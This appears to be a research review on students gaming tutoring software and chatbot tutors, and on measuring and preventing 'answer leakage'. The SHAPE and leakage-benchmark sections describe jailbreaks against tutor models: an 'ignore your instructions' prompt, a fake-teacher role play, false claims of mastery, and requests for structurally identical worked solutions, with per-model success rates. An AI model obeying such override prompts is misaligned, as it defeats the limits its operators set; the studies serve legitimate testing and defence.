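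Because students would be randomly assigned to the versions, the planned study could show whether the features in the earlier comparison cause gaming or are only correlated with it. Observers would also record boredom and confusion to see whether they decrease when gaming does.

Baker cautioned that the third version might keep students working on the lesson but make what they learn from it less useful. Other research suggested that students who learn from problems with extra story text may find it harder to apply their knowledge elsewhere.

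### Games and delayed help

Vanacore and colleagues analysed the largest of these experiments, which randomly assigned seventh-graders to four kinds of algebra software for nine half-hour sessions. Their analysis covers 1,976 students in 10 schools. One group used ordinary ASSISTments problems, with hints on request and immediate marks. Another had the same problems in test mode, with one attempt at each question and no hints or marks until the end of the problem set.

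The other two groups played games. In DragonBox, students isolate a box with a dragon in it, which amounts to solving for x. Algebraic symbols appear only gradually. In From Here to There!, students drag numbers and symbols to turn one expression into another.

The researchers wanted to know which version was best for students who game, but they measured gaming only in the ordinary version. They used students' earlier test scores, attitudes and other background data to estimate how much each student in the other groups would have gamed the ordinary version. Random assignment makes this reasonable, since each group should contain a similar mix of students.

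The estimated effect of each alternative is a + b × g, where g is the student's tendency to game (0 for the average student), a is the effect on the average student, and b is how much the effect changes as g rises by 1. For delayed help, a is −0.10 and b is 0.10. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the post-test, compared with the ordinary version.

| Alternative | Low tendency to game (g = −1) | Average (g = 0) | High tendency (g = 1) |
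|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed hints and marks | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| DragonBox | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| From Here to There! | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.07 |

Delayed help made the average student do slightly worse and made no difference to a student with a gaming tendency of 1. The estimated effect was positive only for students above that level, who made up about 5% of the total. A school that delayed help for everyone would therefore probably lose more than it gained. The researchers also estimated about a 10% chance that heavier gamers gain nothing extra from the delay.

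Delaying help closed only a small part of the gap in post-test scores between students who were more and less prone to gaming. In the ordinary version, each extra point on the measure of tendency to game was associated with a score 0.51 standard deviations lower. In the delayed version, where students could neither click through hints nor guess until the software accepted an answer, the difference was still about 0.41 standard deviations. Either gaming accounts for only a minor part of these students' poor results, or they lost almost as much from going without help as they gained from not gaming.

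The two games had different effects, so making a lesson into a game isn't enough by itself to help students. DragonBox seemed to help students whether or not they tended to game. From Here to There! didn't help the average student and probably slightly hurt those who gamed a lot. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that its goals are more abstract and that students have to work out the scoring, which could frustrate students who game when they are confused. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Richey and colleagues, in which a game version of a tutor reduced gaming and improved learning, apparently because students gamed less.

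Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding immediate hints and marks only while a student is gaming. This would avoid most of the harm to the average student, but it relies on a detector that may be wrong about half the students it flags. A student wrongly flagged for making honest mistakes would lose hints when they were needed, and might well become frustrated enough to start guessing.

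## How students get round chatbot tutors in real courses

Chatbot tutors keep a record of what students ask for, but reading thousands of messages takes a long time, so researchers often have another language model score them. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 500 conversations from four university courses. In three of the courses, students could choose to use tools that their teachers had set up to guide them. In the fourth, a computer science course, students could use StudyChat for all their coursework. StudyChat is an assistant like ChatGPT and had no instructions to teach by guiding.

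### How often students resist guidance

Kobler and colleagues' scaffolding resistance score measures how often students reject a tutor's hints and leading questions. A language model finds each message in which the tutor offers such guidance, then classifies the student's reply. For example, a tutor might ask what to do to both sides of 2 + 3x = 20. A student who answers "take away 2?" accepts the guidance. One who writes "just tell me x" resists it, and one who pastes in the next problem bypasses it. The score is:

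resistance = (resisting replies + 0.5 × bypassing replies) / scaffolding attempts

If a tutor offers guidance ten times, and the student accepts it five times, resists it twice and bypasses it three times, the score is (2 + 1.5) / 10, or 0.35, because each bypass counts as half. A reply that mixes engagement with resistance adds 0.25 to the numerator.

The researchers based these weights on their teaching experience. A student who ignores two questions scores the same as one who demands the answer once. The classification seems fairly reliable. GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 when the model judged one exchange at a time, and two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.64. But both raters helped write the paper, so they may have shared assumptions that other teachers would not.

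Average resistance was 0.227 on the guiding tools and 0.223 on StudyChat. Kobler and colleagues conclude that students avoid guidance whatever system they use. But StudyChat's designers did not set it up to guide students, so its occasional hints may be quite different from those of a tutor that keeps asking questions.

The paper also reports figures of 49.0% for ignoring guidance, 20.8% for rewording a request to avoid it and 18.3% for asking directly for the answer. These are probably shares of the replies in which students resisted or bypassed the tutor. They can't be shares of all replies to guidance, because the resistance score would then be about 0.53, more than twice the reported average, even if ignoring and rewording both count as bypassing.

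Each reply that resists or bypasses guidance adds at least half a point, so a score of 0.227 means that students did this with at most about 45% of the guidance. That is a lot, but it doesn't support the paper's statement that students "systematically avoided" scaffolding.

### Answer-seeking on guiding and open platforms

Kobler and colleagues also classified conversations by what students were looking for. On the guiding tools, 66.5% of conversations were mainly answer-seeking, 15.5% were exploratory and 18.0% were mixed. On StudyChat, 92.0% were answer-seeking and only 2.0% were exploratory. For comparison, *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of college students in science and engineering used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

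The table shows the average scores for each platform. Learning orientation is the share of a student's messages that explore the material instead of asking for solutions, weighted by the model's confidence. The platforms differed in subject and purpose as well as in guidance, so the gap between them may not be due to guidance making students more curious.

| Tool | Used for | Learning orientation | Resistance |
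|---|---|---|---|
| DrMattTabolism | Biochemistry, first half of the course | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| DrNucleicAlice | Biochemistry, second half of the course | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MEDS2004 | Practice with past medical science exams | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| OLiMent | Reflecting on progress in data science | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| StudyChat | Computer science coursework | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Although MEDS2004 is a guiding tool, its students had a lower learning orientation than StudyChat users. It took students through past exam questions in a fixed order, which left little room to explore. Kobler and colleagues accept that these students were using the tool as its designers intended. A student practising for an exam has good reason to ask for the next question and then check the answer.

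The scoring may also have overstated solution-seeking in StudyChat. The scoring instructions list a request for code as a sign of solution-seeking, and programming students have more reason than biochemistry students to ask for code.

Kobler and colleagues conclude that the way a course uses a chatbot predicts students' behaviour better than the chatbot's design does. Students concentrated their use of the optional tools around exams, and 59.7% of all DrNucleicAlice use came in a single exam week. They used StudyChat more evenly through the term, plausibly because it was built into weekly assignments. But StudyChat was both the only tool built into coursework and the only one without guidance, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

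### The stricter Socratic tutor

DrMattTabolism and DrNucleicAlice allow a closer comparison because the same biochemistry students used one after the other. DrMattTabolism gave answers when students pressed for them, but kept adding questions. According to Kobler and colleagues, DrNucleicAlice was more strictly Socratic and replied only with guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Resistance about doubled, from 0.156 with DrMattTabolism to 0.326 with DrNucleicAlice, and the average conversation grew from 9.0 messages to 14.5.

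Students may have pushed back harder against the stricter tutor because it withheld more, but they also used it later in the term, when they were more tired and closer to exams, and were studying molecular biology instead of metabolism. The researchers think end-of-term pressure probably contributed.

The two system prompts, which the paper reproduces, make it harder to attribute the difference to strictness. DrMattTabolism was instructed to avoid direct answers, with no exception for students who were stuck. DrNucleicAlice was instructed to explain the answer if hints had failed, and to give it to students who were completely unable to respond. A student who learned this had a reason to claim to be stuck, so some of the extra resistance could come from students trying to get the answer this way.

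### Where automatic detection failed

Resistance and learning orientation can be scored for each exchange, but Kobler and colleagues also assessed whether whole conversations were about homework. They used a model to detect signs such as numbered questions, exam wording and jumps between unrelated problems. It flagged 72% of MEDS2004 conversations as assignment-related, whereas human raters found substantial dependence on assignments in only 7%.

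The model's error is understandable, because MEDS2004 supplied past exam questions for practice, so legitimate conversations contained the same formal wording as pasted homework. A person who knows how the tool works can allow for that. The paper's results table also gives 72% as the model's average score for the course, so the figure may not be a count of conversations, but the model clearly overestimated.

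The problem extended beyond this course. On a five-point scale, the model's ratings averaged 3.00 and the human raters' averaged 1.49. The raters gave the lowest possible rating to 81% of the conversations they checked. This also casts doubt on the claim in the paper's abstract that students whose course builds in a chatbot ask it to solve assignment questions copied word for word. According to the results section, students rarely paste in assignment text and usually put homework questions in their own words.

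A teacher who used this detector to look for cheating would accuse many students who were revising. Kobler and colleagues similarly warn that false positives could make such systems useless for policing academic integrity.

### Students in benchmarks and students in courses

Neagu and colleagues measure how far students go along with a tutor, which they call student uptake. A language model scores the student from 1 to 5 at each turn. A student who answers the tutor's question or tries the step it suggests scores high, and one who ignores the question and sets a new topic scores low. The researchers average the scores for a chat and convert the average, m, to a scale from −1 to +1 using uptake = (m − 3) / 2, so a chat that averages 4 has an uptake of 0.5. They score the tutor's scaffolding separately, from 1 to 5.

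The researchers wanted to compare real courses with benchmarks, the standard collections of tutoring conversations that developers use to test chatbot tutors. Benchmarks often use a language model as a simulated student. The paper reports 9,490 chats in total, but the scored chats in its tables add up to 9,098.

| Collection | Tutor and student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial (benchmark) | Human tutor, simulated student | 3.70 | 0.75 |
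| MathTutorBench (benchmark) | Human tutor, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k (benchmark) | Human tutor, real student | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS (benchmark) | Chatbot tutor, simulated student | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA (Khan Academy mathematics) | Guiding chatbot, real student | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U (English writing) | Guiding chatbot, real student | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat (university science and engineering) | Guiding chatbot, real student | 2.86 | 0.30 |
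| StudyChat (computer science) | Ordinary chatbot, real student | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat (university mathematics) | Ordinary chatbot, real student | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Uptake was much lower in RECIPE4U and StemChat than in any benchmark. CoMTA is an exception among the guiding chatbots, but its creators selected it to show effective uses of AI for learning. A tutor that does well with the cooperative students in a benchmark may therefore encounter less cooperative ones in a course.

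Unrealistic simulated students don't fully explain this difference, because the students in QATD2k were real and followed their human tutors about as closely as simulated students did in MathDial. This fits Neagu and colleagues' view that people feel less obliged to cooperate with a chatbot. The difference could also reflect age, since the QATD2k students were at school and most of the others were at university. Another possible explanation is who started the conversation, since the tutor opens with a question in the benchmarks, while students in the courses arrive with their own questions.

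Two human raters agreed with about 79% of the model's scores, which is reasonable. But the low scores for StudyChat and MathsChat are partly due to how the measure is defined, because an ordinary chatbot gives students little guidance to take up. StudyChat also appears in Kobler and colleagues' data, so the two papers' evidence about it isn't fully independent.

Among the guiding chatbots, more scaffolding was associated with somewhat more uptake (a rank correlation of 0.35). This doesn't establish that better guidance causes more uptake, because when a student insists on an answer and the chatbot gives in, the student's behaviour lowers both scores.

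### A button that turns the guidance off

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave students a permitted way to bypass a tutor's restrictions. In one lab of an introductory programming course, a chatbot explained concepts but was instructed not to write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press "See Solution" to get an answer without that restriction. Students had to write a function in one of the lab's three problems and find a bug in each of the other two.

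Half of the 885 students never pressed the button. Another 18% used it on one problem, 18% on two and 14% on all three. The teachers had told students they were welcome to use it, but some of those who didn't said using it felt like cheating.

The set-up may have encouraged students to use the button. The guarded chatbot did not receive the text of the problem, but the version behind the button did, and some students may have used the button for that reason. The instructions for the first problem also told students to ask the chatbot to write the function, which the guarded version would refuse to do. On that problem, 39% of students used the button, compared with 17% on the next.

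The most common reason students gave in their written comments was that they were stuck or wanted to check their work, and some said they worked backwards from the solution. Others were short of time or curious about what the model would produce. A few blamed their own lack of self-control, including one who wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy."

The records only partly support the explanation about time pressure. Students who started on the last day used the button no more often than those who started in the middle of the week. The weakest quarter of students made 52% of their solution requests on the last day, but they also did 52% of their other work then.

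OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. In this mode, the chatbot asks guiding questions and checks understanding instead of simply giving an answer. At launch, users could switch the mode on or off in the middle of a conversation, so a student who tired of the questions could turn it off and ask again without having to persuade the tutor or invent a pretext.

Because students can switch study mode off, it is useful mainly to those who want guidance, unless someone else controls when they use it. Google's Gemini has a comparable feature called Guided Learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built it into half of the weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students in those lessons had a set task and a teacher in the room, unlike a student doing homework alone.

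### Leaving for another chatbot

Students can also get round a strict tutor by opening a different chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues recorded how often this happened in an experiment with 132 students in an introductory Python course. They randomly assigned each student to one of four tutors. Two were Socratic tutors told to reply only with questions. The other two gave brief, direct explanations but also withheld complete solutions. Only one tutor of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

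Overall, 20 students (15%) said they had used another chatbot. The rate was highest with the Socratic tutor that could see students' work, at 7 of 30 (23%), compared with 9% to 15% for the other three. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The true rates may be higher, since students were reporting their own behavior and the assignment had told them to use the tutor provided.

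Of the 20 students who left, 17 complained of inadequate guidance. Four said the tutor went in circles, and one of them said it kept answering questions with more questions. Students rated the Socratic tutor that could see their work significantly lower than the others for helping them complete the task.

A transcript can be misleading when students leave the tutor. If a student asks one question, gets a hint and then copies a full solution from ChatGPT, the transcript looks like that of a student who needed only one hint. Kobler and colleagues' scores, for example, cannot count this kind of bypassing.

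### What students do between messages

Chat transcripts also leave out the work students do between messages. In *TutorTrace*, Barron, Tang and colleagues (2026) logged every edit and program run alongside the chat for 480 students in two introductory Python courses. Two students might both write "it still doesn't work", but the log would show whether one of them had spent five minutes trying to fix the code first.

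Students neither changed nor ran their code in 46% of the 686 gaps between messages that the researchers analysed. The researchers call these gaps passive. The tutor's prompt told it to begin with guiding questions, and a student who thought about such a question and typed an answer would also count as passive. A passive gap is therefore not necessarily the chat equivalent of clicking straight to the next hint.

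Students also finished the task almost as often in sessions with passive gaps (81%) as in those where they made brief attempts during the gaps (84%). The completion rate was lowest, at 50%, in sessions with long gaps in which students spent a lot of time thinking but ran their code relatively little. These students may have needed more help. Completion is a poor measure of learning here because the tutor could have done much of the work.

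Barron and colleagues then gave the tutor information about what each student had just been doing and advice on how to respond. In a morning class with the ordinary tutor, 50.0% of gaps were passive, compared with 20.7% in an afternoon class with the informed tutor. A tutor with this information could sensibly ask students who haven't tried anything to make an attempt first. But the researchers didn't assign students to the classes at random, and they didn't measure learning.

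### Whether bypassing the tutor harms learning

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing a tutor often reflects a mismatch between the tutor's goal and the student's, and need not harm learning. A guiding question may help someone who has just run into difficulty but frustrate someone who has been stuck for hours and needs a direct answer. Another student may ignore the tutor's question to ask about a more basic gap they have noticed in their knowledge. The last two students would score low on uptake even though they are making sensible decisions about their own learning.

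This is a good reason not to treat every low score as misuse, but Neagu and colleagues didn't measure what students learned, so they can't tell how often bypassing was sensible. They cite Yang and colleagues, who found that students who wanted to master the material asked chatbots more conceptual questions, while those who wanted to avoid work asked more about how to implement a solution. So some mismatches of goals arise because the student doesn't want to learn the material.

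Kapoor and colleagues' exam results are consistent with both kinds of bypassing. Students who used "See Solution" on one or two of the three problems averaged 72 and 73 on supervised exams, about the same as those who never used it (73). Students who used it on all three averaged 66. Using the button is unlikely to have caused that gap, since the lab task counted for 0.1% of the course grade and the exams covered the whole course. More likely, weaker students needed the solutions more often.

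The best evidence of harm comes from a field experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) first reported it in a working paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, and published it in PNAS in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with ordinary ChatGPT, another with a version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, and a third without AI.

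KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the working paper's results, all compared with the students who had no AI.

| Group | Correct practice problems | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| ChatGPT that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

For every 10 practice problems that students without AI solved, similar students solved about 15 with ordinary ChatGPT and 23 with the hint-giving version. But neither version raised test scores, and ordinary ChatGPT lowered them. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have wrongly concluded that both versions helped students learn.

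The experiment supports withholding answers, at least over several lessons on material that students will have to do alone. But it compared groups given different chatbots, and students who persuaded the hint-giving version to reveal an answer still counted in that version's group. The group's average result therefore includes the effect of any bypassing, and can't show how bypassing affected the students who tried it. Rewriting the chatbot's instructions may also have changed more than whether it gave answers away.

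Unrestricted access to a chatbot does not always lower students' scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a 2026 trial by Franco and colleagues, in which 572 University of Nottingham students had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. Some had only a web browser, some had ChatGPT, and some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, but neither ChatGPT group differed detectably from the browser group on a test without AI. A single short session may be too little for harm to build up. The same review includes trials in which students who had used ChatGPT later scored higher on exams without it.

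Other recent trials provide good evidence that chatbot tutors can teach. *StudentBench* (2026), which had 2,383 participants, found that AI tutoring and expert human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British secondary school students, in which Google's LearnLM did at least as well as human tutors. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message and could rewrite it before the student saw it, which is very different from leaving a student alone with a chatbot that may give in. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes with a "conditional yes", as the benefits depend partly on how students engage.

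A tutor shouldn't necessarily withhold as much as possible. After Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, students had to explain a bug they had fixed. About 64% of those with the direct tutors gave a complete explanation, compared with about 49% of those with the Socratic tutors. By the published figures, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 13 if the two styles worked equally well, so the result is suggestive at most. The researchers also excluded many students who signed up but didn't finish or didn't use the chatbot. They cite a study by Tran and colleagues in which slower, Socratic conversations produced larger learning gains, especially for students who knew less at the start. Faster conversations helped more advanced students at first, but those students remembered less later.

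If the right amount of help varies this much, letting students decide when to skip the guidance has some appeal, but they may not know when they have learned enough to do so. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish experiment, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A student who has been stuck for an hour can probably tell that another hint won't help, but a student who has just read a clear solution will find it much harder to tell whether they could have produced it themselves.

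## What counts as a chatbot tutor giving the answer away

Answer leakage occurs when a chatbot tutor reveals an answer, or a decisive step, that its designers wanted it to withhold. Researchers usually report it as a leakage rate, the share of conversations in which the tutor reveals the answer. Unlike an intelligent tutoring system, a chatbot tutor has no fixed last hint that states the answer. It can reveal part of an answer, or reveal all of it indirectly, so researchers have to decide how much disclosure counts as a leak.

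### Five ways to give away a bus fare

*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) uses a word problem about a bus that travels for 3 hours at 54 km per hour and then for 2 hours at 41 km per hour. The fare is 7 cents per kilometre, and the student has to find the total fare. The bus travels 162 km and then 82 km, or 244 km in all, so the fare is 1,708 cents. The table shows five ways a tutor might give the answer away, with invented replies.

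| What the tutor gives away | Sample reply | What is left for the student |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | "The fare is 1,708 cents." | Nothing |
| The decisive step | "Multiply each speed by its time to get the two distances." | Two distances, a sum and the price |
| All but a trivial step | "The bus goes 162 + 82 = 244 km. What is 244 × 7?" | One multiplication |
| The answer in parts | "The total is 244 km," after earlier replies gave 162 km and 82 km | One multiplication |
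| Confirmation of a guess | "Yes, 1,708 is right." | Nothing |

These replies can't be strictly ranked from harmless to harmful. A student who is told only "1,708 cents" still has to work out the method to solve the next problem. The reply about speeds and times, however, may give away the one idea the lesson is meant to teach. The last multiplication is also trivial only for students who can already multiply.

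Confirming 1,708 gives the answer away if the student guessed it. If the student calculated it, the confirmation is useful feedback, much like the green mark in an intelligent tutoring system. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) lists immediate confirmation as a risk because the student hasn't had to check the work first.

Wrong guesses can also draw out the answer. In an example from Hazra and colleagues, a student asks whether x = 2 solves 3x + 5 = 20, and the tutor replies with x = 5 and the full working. A more patient student could ask whether the answer is above or below some number, halving the range each time. For a whole number from 1 to 2,048, 11 such replies are enough, though each reveals little on its own.

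### Answers in instalments

Muttineni and colleagues therefore ask what a student could work out after reading a reply, given everything the tutor has already revealed. They count a step as within reach if the tutor has stated its result. A step is also within reach if the tutor has demonstrated that type of step in a worked solution and the student can reach every earlier step it depends on. Their software withholds a reply that would put the final answer within reach. It also withholds a reply if this fraction would exceed a limit, normally 0.5:

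steps within reach that the student has not done / all steps that the student has not done

The bus problem has four steps. If the tutor has already told a student both distances, adding that the total is 244 km would put three of the four steps within reach, a share of 0.75, so the software withholds the reply. Another student has worked out both distances alone and has two steps left. Telling this student the total would put one of those two within reach, a share of 0.5, so the software allows it.

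The rule also covers a student who asks for a full solution to a "practice" problem with a different bus and different numbers. The solution contains none of the results for the original problem but shows every step needed to solve it. The researchers tested such requests with two small language models as tutors and scripted students. The requests succeeded 58% of the time with one tutor and 100% with the other. Checking each reply, or each session, didn't reduce these rates. Keeping a record across sessions and comparing the structure of the solutions reduced them to 8% and 18%.

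It is debatable whether a tutor gives the answer away by solving a different problem with the same structure, since studying worked examples can be a good way to learn. The system in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) can permit such an example as long as the tutor doesn't reveal the answer to the original problem.

### Permission from the teacher

Kadir counts a reply as a leak if it reveals more than the tutor is allowed to reveal at that moment. At the strictest of five levels, the tutor may only ask for the student's next step. At looser levels, it may break the problem into parts, state a concept or name a procedure, and at the loosest it may give a complete worked answer. "Multiply each speed by its time" is a leak at the strictest level but acceptable where the tutor may name a procedure and leave the calculation to the student.

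Permission for a full answer has to come from a teacher's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. A student's claim to have permission doesn't count. In a test of these rules, the software accepted all 20 genuine permissions and rejected all 20 students' claims. Looking up a permission is easier for the software than judging whether a student is telling the truth.

### Direct answers after mastery: SHAPE

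In *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whether a direct answer counts as leakage depends on what the student knows. *SHAPE* defines a pedagogical jailbreak as a student using prompts designed to get a solution instead of guidance. The tutor may answer directly if the student has mastered every concept the problem requires and the concepts those build on. Otherwise, a direct answer counts as unsafe.

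For example, in one problem the student must find the projection of one vector onto another, which requires knowing about dot products, vector lengths and projections. A tutor may give the answer to a student who has mastered all three. If the student hasn't learned projections, the tutor should ask a question that helps the student learn them.

The researchers built a map of 211 linear algebra concepts and used it to label 1,786 problems. They paired the problems with imaginary students who had different gaps in their knowledge, making 9,087 student-problem pairs. The tests used random samples of 200 pairs and scored one reply to each request. The researchers gave each tutor a list of what the student knew and didn't know, and instructed it to answer directly only if the student had no gaps.

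Some requests included one of two jailbreaks. One told the tutor to ignore its instructions, answer directly and ask no questions. The other, called role play, claimed that the user was a mathematics teacher and gave the tutor a new identity that lost credits for every word that wasn't part of the solution. The table shows results for six of the 14 models.

| Model | Withheld the answer from students with a gap | Same, with role play | Answered students with no gap | Same, with role play |
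|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 24% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66% | 39% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 4% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| SocraticLM-8B | 5% | 2% | 98% | 98% |

Qwen3-80B looks like an excellent tutor in the first column because it withheld the answer from nearly everyone, including students who had mastered the material. With role play, it answered nearly everyone. It didn't adapt to the student in either case. GPT-5 adapted in both, although with role play it still gave the answer to about a quarter of the students with gaps in their knowledge.

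A tutor can withhold the answer and still teach badly, so the researchers also checked whether its question addressed something the student was missing. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5 asked such a question in 96% of the replies in which it withheld the answer, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Students can also pretend to know the material. When they did, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of withholding answers fell from 94% to 74%, while Claude Opus 4.5's barely changed. For GPT-5, the paper reports a fall from 100% to 92%, but its main results list the starting rate as 91%, so pretending may have had no effect.

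The researchers then had a separate program decide whether to give the student the answer. A language model lists the concepts the problem needs, and the program compares them with the student's record. It then sends the request either to a model instructed to answer or to one instructed to teach. Under whichever jailbreak worked better, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld the answer 92% of the time, up from 24%. GPT-5 improved from 74% to 86%, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached only 1%.

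The benchmark assumes that the tutor has a correct record of what the student knows, which is the hardest part to provide in a real course. It also treats each concept as either mastered or not, which leaves out partial knowledge and misconceptions. A student may know every concept in a problem and still need practice at combining them. In the bus problem, a student could understand speed, distance and price but not see which to calculate first, and a direct answer would take away the chance to practise working that out.

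### Single replies and longer conversations: SafeTutors

Hazra and colleagues' benchmark, SafeTutors, covers a wider range of ways a tutor can harm learning, in 11 categories. It contains 3,135 single student messages and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In one conversation, the student first asks for an explanation of a problem about socks, then demands the answer, and finally asks the tutor to solve the whole problem. The researchers tested 11 models and had three other models judge the replies by majority vote.

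The paper's most prominent result is that "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% with single messages to 77.8% in longer conversations. These figures come from a category that covers excessive trust, loss of independence and emotional attachment in the student's relationship with the tutor, so they do not measure how often tutors gave answers away.

The researchers counted a reply as giving the answer away if it revealed the final answer or a key intermediate step. They measured this directly only for single messages. The highest rate was 37.9%, for Qwen2.5-72B in chemistry. Even the most cautious models gave answers away in 14% to 16% of replies.

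Cognitive risk is the closest measure of giving the answer away for both single messages and longer conversations. It includes giving a complete answer or ready-made reasoning, but also teaching steps without explaining why they work. In mathematics, the average rose from about 73% with single messages to 87% in longer conversations. For GPT-5-mini, it rose from 50% to 92%.

These results show that a tutor can pass a test of single replies and still fail when a student keeps asking. They don't show that tutors become more willing to give answers as a conversation goes on. The researchers wrote the longer conversations so that the student would press harder, and they counted a conversation as harmful if the problem appeared at any point, so more replies meant more chances to fail. If a tutor had an independent one-in-five chance of failing in each reply, it would fail at least once in about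 74% of six-reply conversations.

### How researchers identify leaks

The simplest method is to search the tutor's replies for the correct answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that a search for the exact final answer found it in up to about 8% of one model's hints and 2% of a larger model's. The paper notes that this method produces some false positives. If the answer to a problem is 7, a search might flag a hint that only repeats "7 cents per kilometre".

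A search for "1,708" would also miss "$17.08", "seventeen hundred and eight" and "244 × 7". Kadir's text checker used more elaborate rules, which also covered equations and intermediate results. After he revised the rules to fit a set of 200 test replies, the checker classified all 200 correctly, but it caught none of the 100 leaks in a new set of replies that disguised the answers in other ways.

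A language model can recognise an answer put in different words, and one that Kadir tested caught 83 of those 100 disguised leaks. But the results depend heavily on which model is judging. When he had three Gemini models judge the same 480 attempts to get an answer out of a tutor, one flagged 275 as leaks, another 41 and the third 16. In a separate set of 599 replies, 181 counted as leaks if at least two of three judges had to flag them, and 392 if one was enough.

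*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) combines the two methods. A program first looks for the digits of the final answer, and a language model then checks whether each match is a leak. This removes many false alarms but misses any leak that doesn't contain those digits. The model's agreement with two human annotators averaged 0.81 on 30 tutor examples, which is good agreement on a small sample.

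People can judge whether a reply leaves the student anything worthwhile to do, but they don't always agree. Agreement among Kadir's three human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.63. The published figures imply that at least two of the three saw a leak in 48 of 236 replies, and that the model judges' majority vote caught only five of those 48. Kadir treats this comparison as exploratory, and the human labels are too inconsistent to settle which replies were leaks. But they suggest that a low leak rate from model judges could leave out many leaks that a teacher would notice.

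Clearer instructions can help annotators agree. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) held four workshops to refine their scoring rules, and their three annotators then agreed closely on 180 tutor replies. However, annotators can agree on a definition that leaves out something important.

### How the definition changes the rate

Suppose a tutor has 100 conversations about the bus fare. It states the final answer in 10 of them, leaves only a trivial step in another 15, gives away just the decisive step in 20 and only confirms a guess in 5. It gives nothing away in the other 50. The same tutor could then have any of these leakage rates:

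| What counts as a leak | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| The final answer | 10% |
| The final answer, or all but a trivial step | 25% |
| Either of those, or the decisive step | 45% |
| Any of those, or a confirmed guess | 50% |

The rate changes again if students who had mastered the material are excluded. Suppose 20 of the 100 students had mastered it, including 8 of the 10 who were told the final answer. Only 2 of the other 80 students were told the answer, so the rate for final answers would be 2.5%.

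*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions* reports that its larger model gave answers away at a rate of 2%, while SafeTutors reports 37.9%. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, since only SafeTutors counted revealing key intermediate steps as giving the answer away. The models, subjects and student messages also differed, so the two figures can't show which tutor was better at withholding answers. The same difficulty affects tests of tutors under pressure and training methods that penalise a tutor for handing over the solution.

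A tutor's leak rate also depends on whether a study counts conversations or replies. Zhao, Knežević and Käser count the share of conversations with a leak, while Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues score each tutor reply. If each of the 100 bus conversations had eight tutor replies, and the tutor stated the final answer once in each of 10 conversations, it would leak in 10% of conversations but only 1.25% of replies.

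## Training a chatbot tutor to withhold answers

Developers who don't want to rely on a system prompt alone can train a model to withhold answers. They can fine-tune it on tutoring dialogues or train it on pairs of replies with one marked as better (preference training). They can also have it tutor a simulated student and reward it based on how the conversation turns out (reinforcement learning).

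What the tutor learns depends partly on the students it practises with. If they all follow its hints, it gets no practice at refusing a student who insists on the answer.

### Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues

Fine-tuning needs many good tutoring dialogues, and few are public, partly because recording real lessons raises privacy concerns. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *MathDial*, avoided this problem by having 91 people with teaching experience tutor a simulated student, and collected 2,861 dialogues about school word problems.

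To find plausible mistakes, the researchers had ChatGPT solve each problem 50 times and took the most common wrong solution. Another language model then played a student who had made that mistake. The teacher could see the correct solution and had to choose a type of move before writing each message. For example, a "focus" move directs the student to the next step, while a "telling" move reveals a strategy or an answer.

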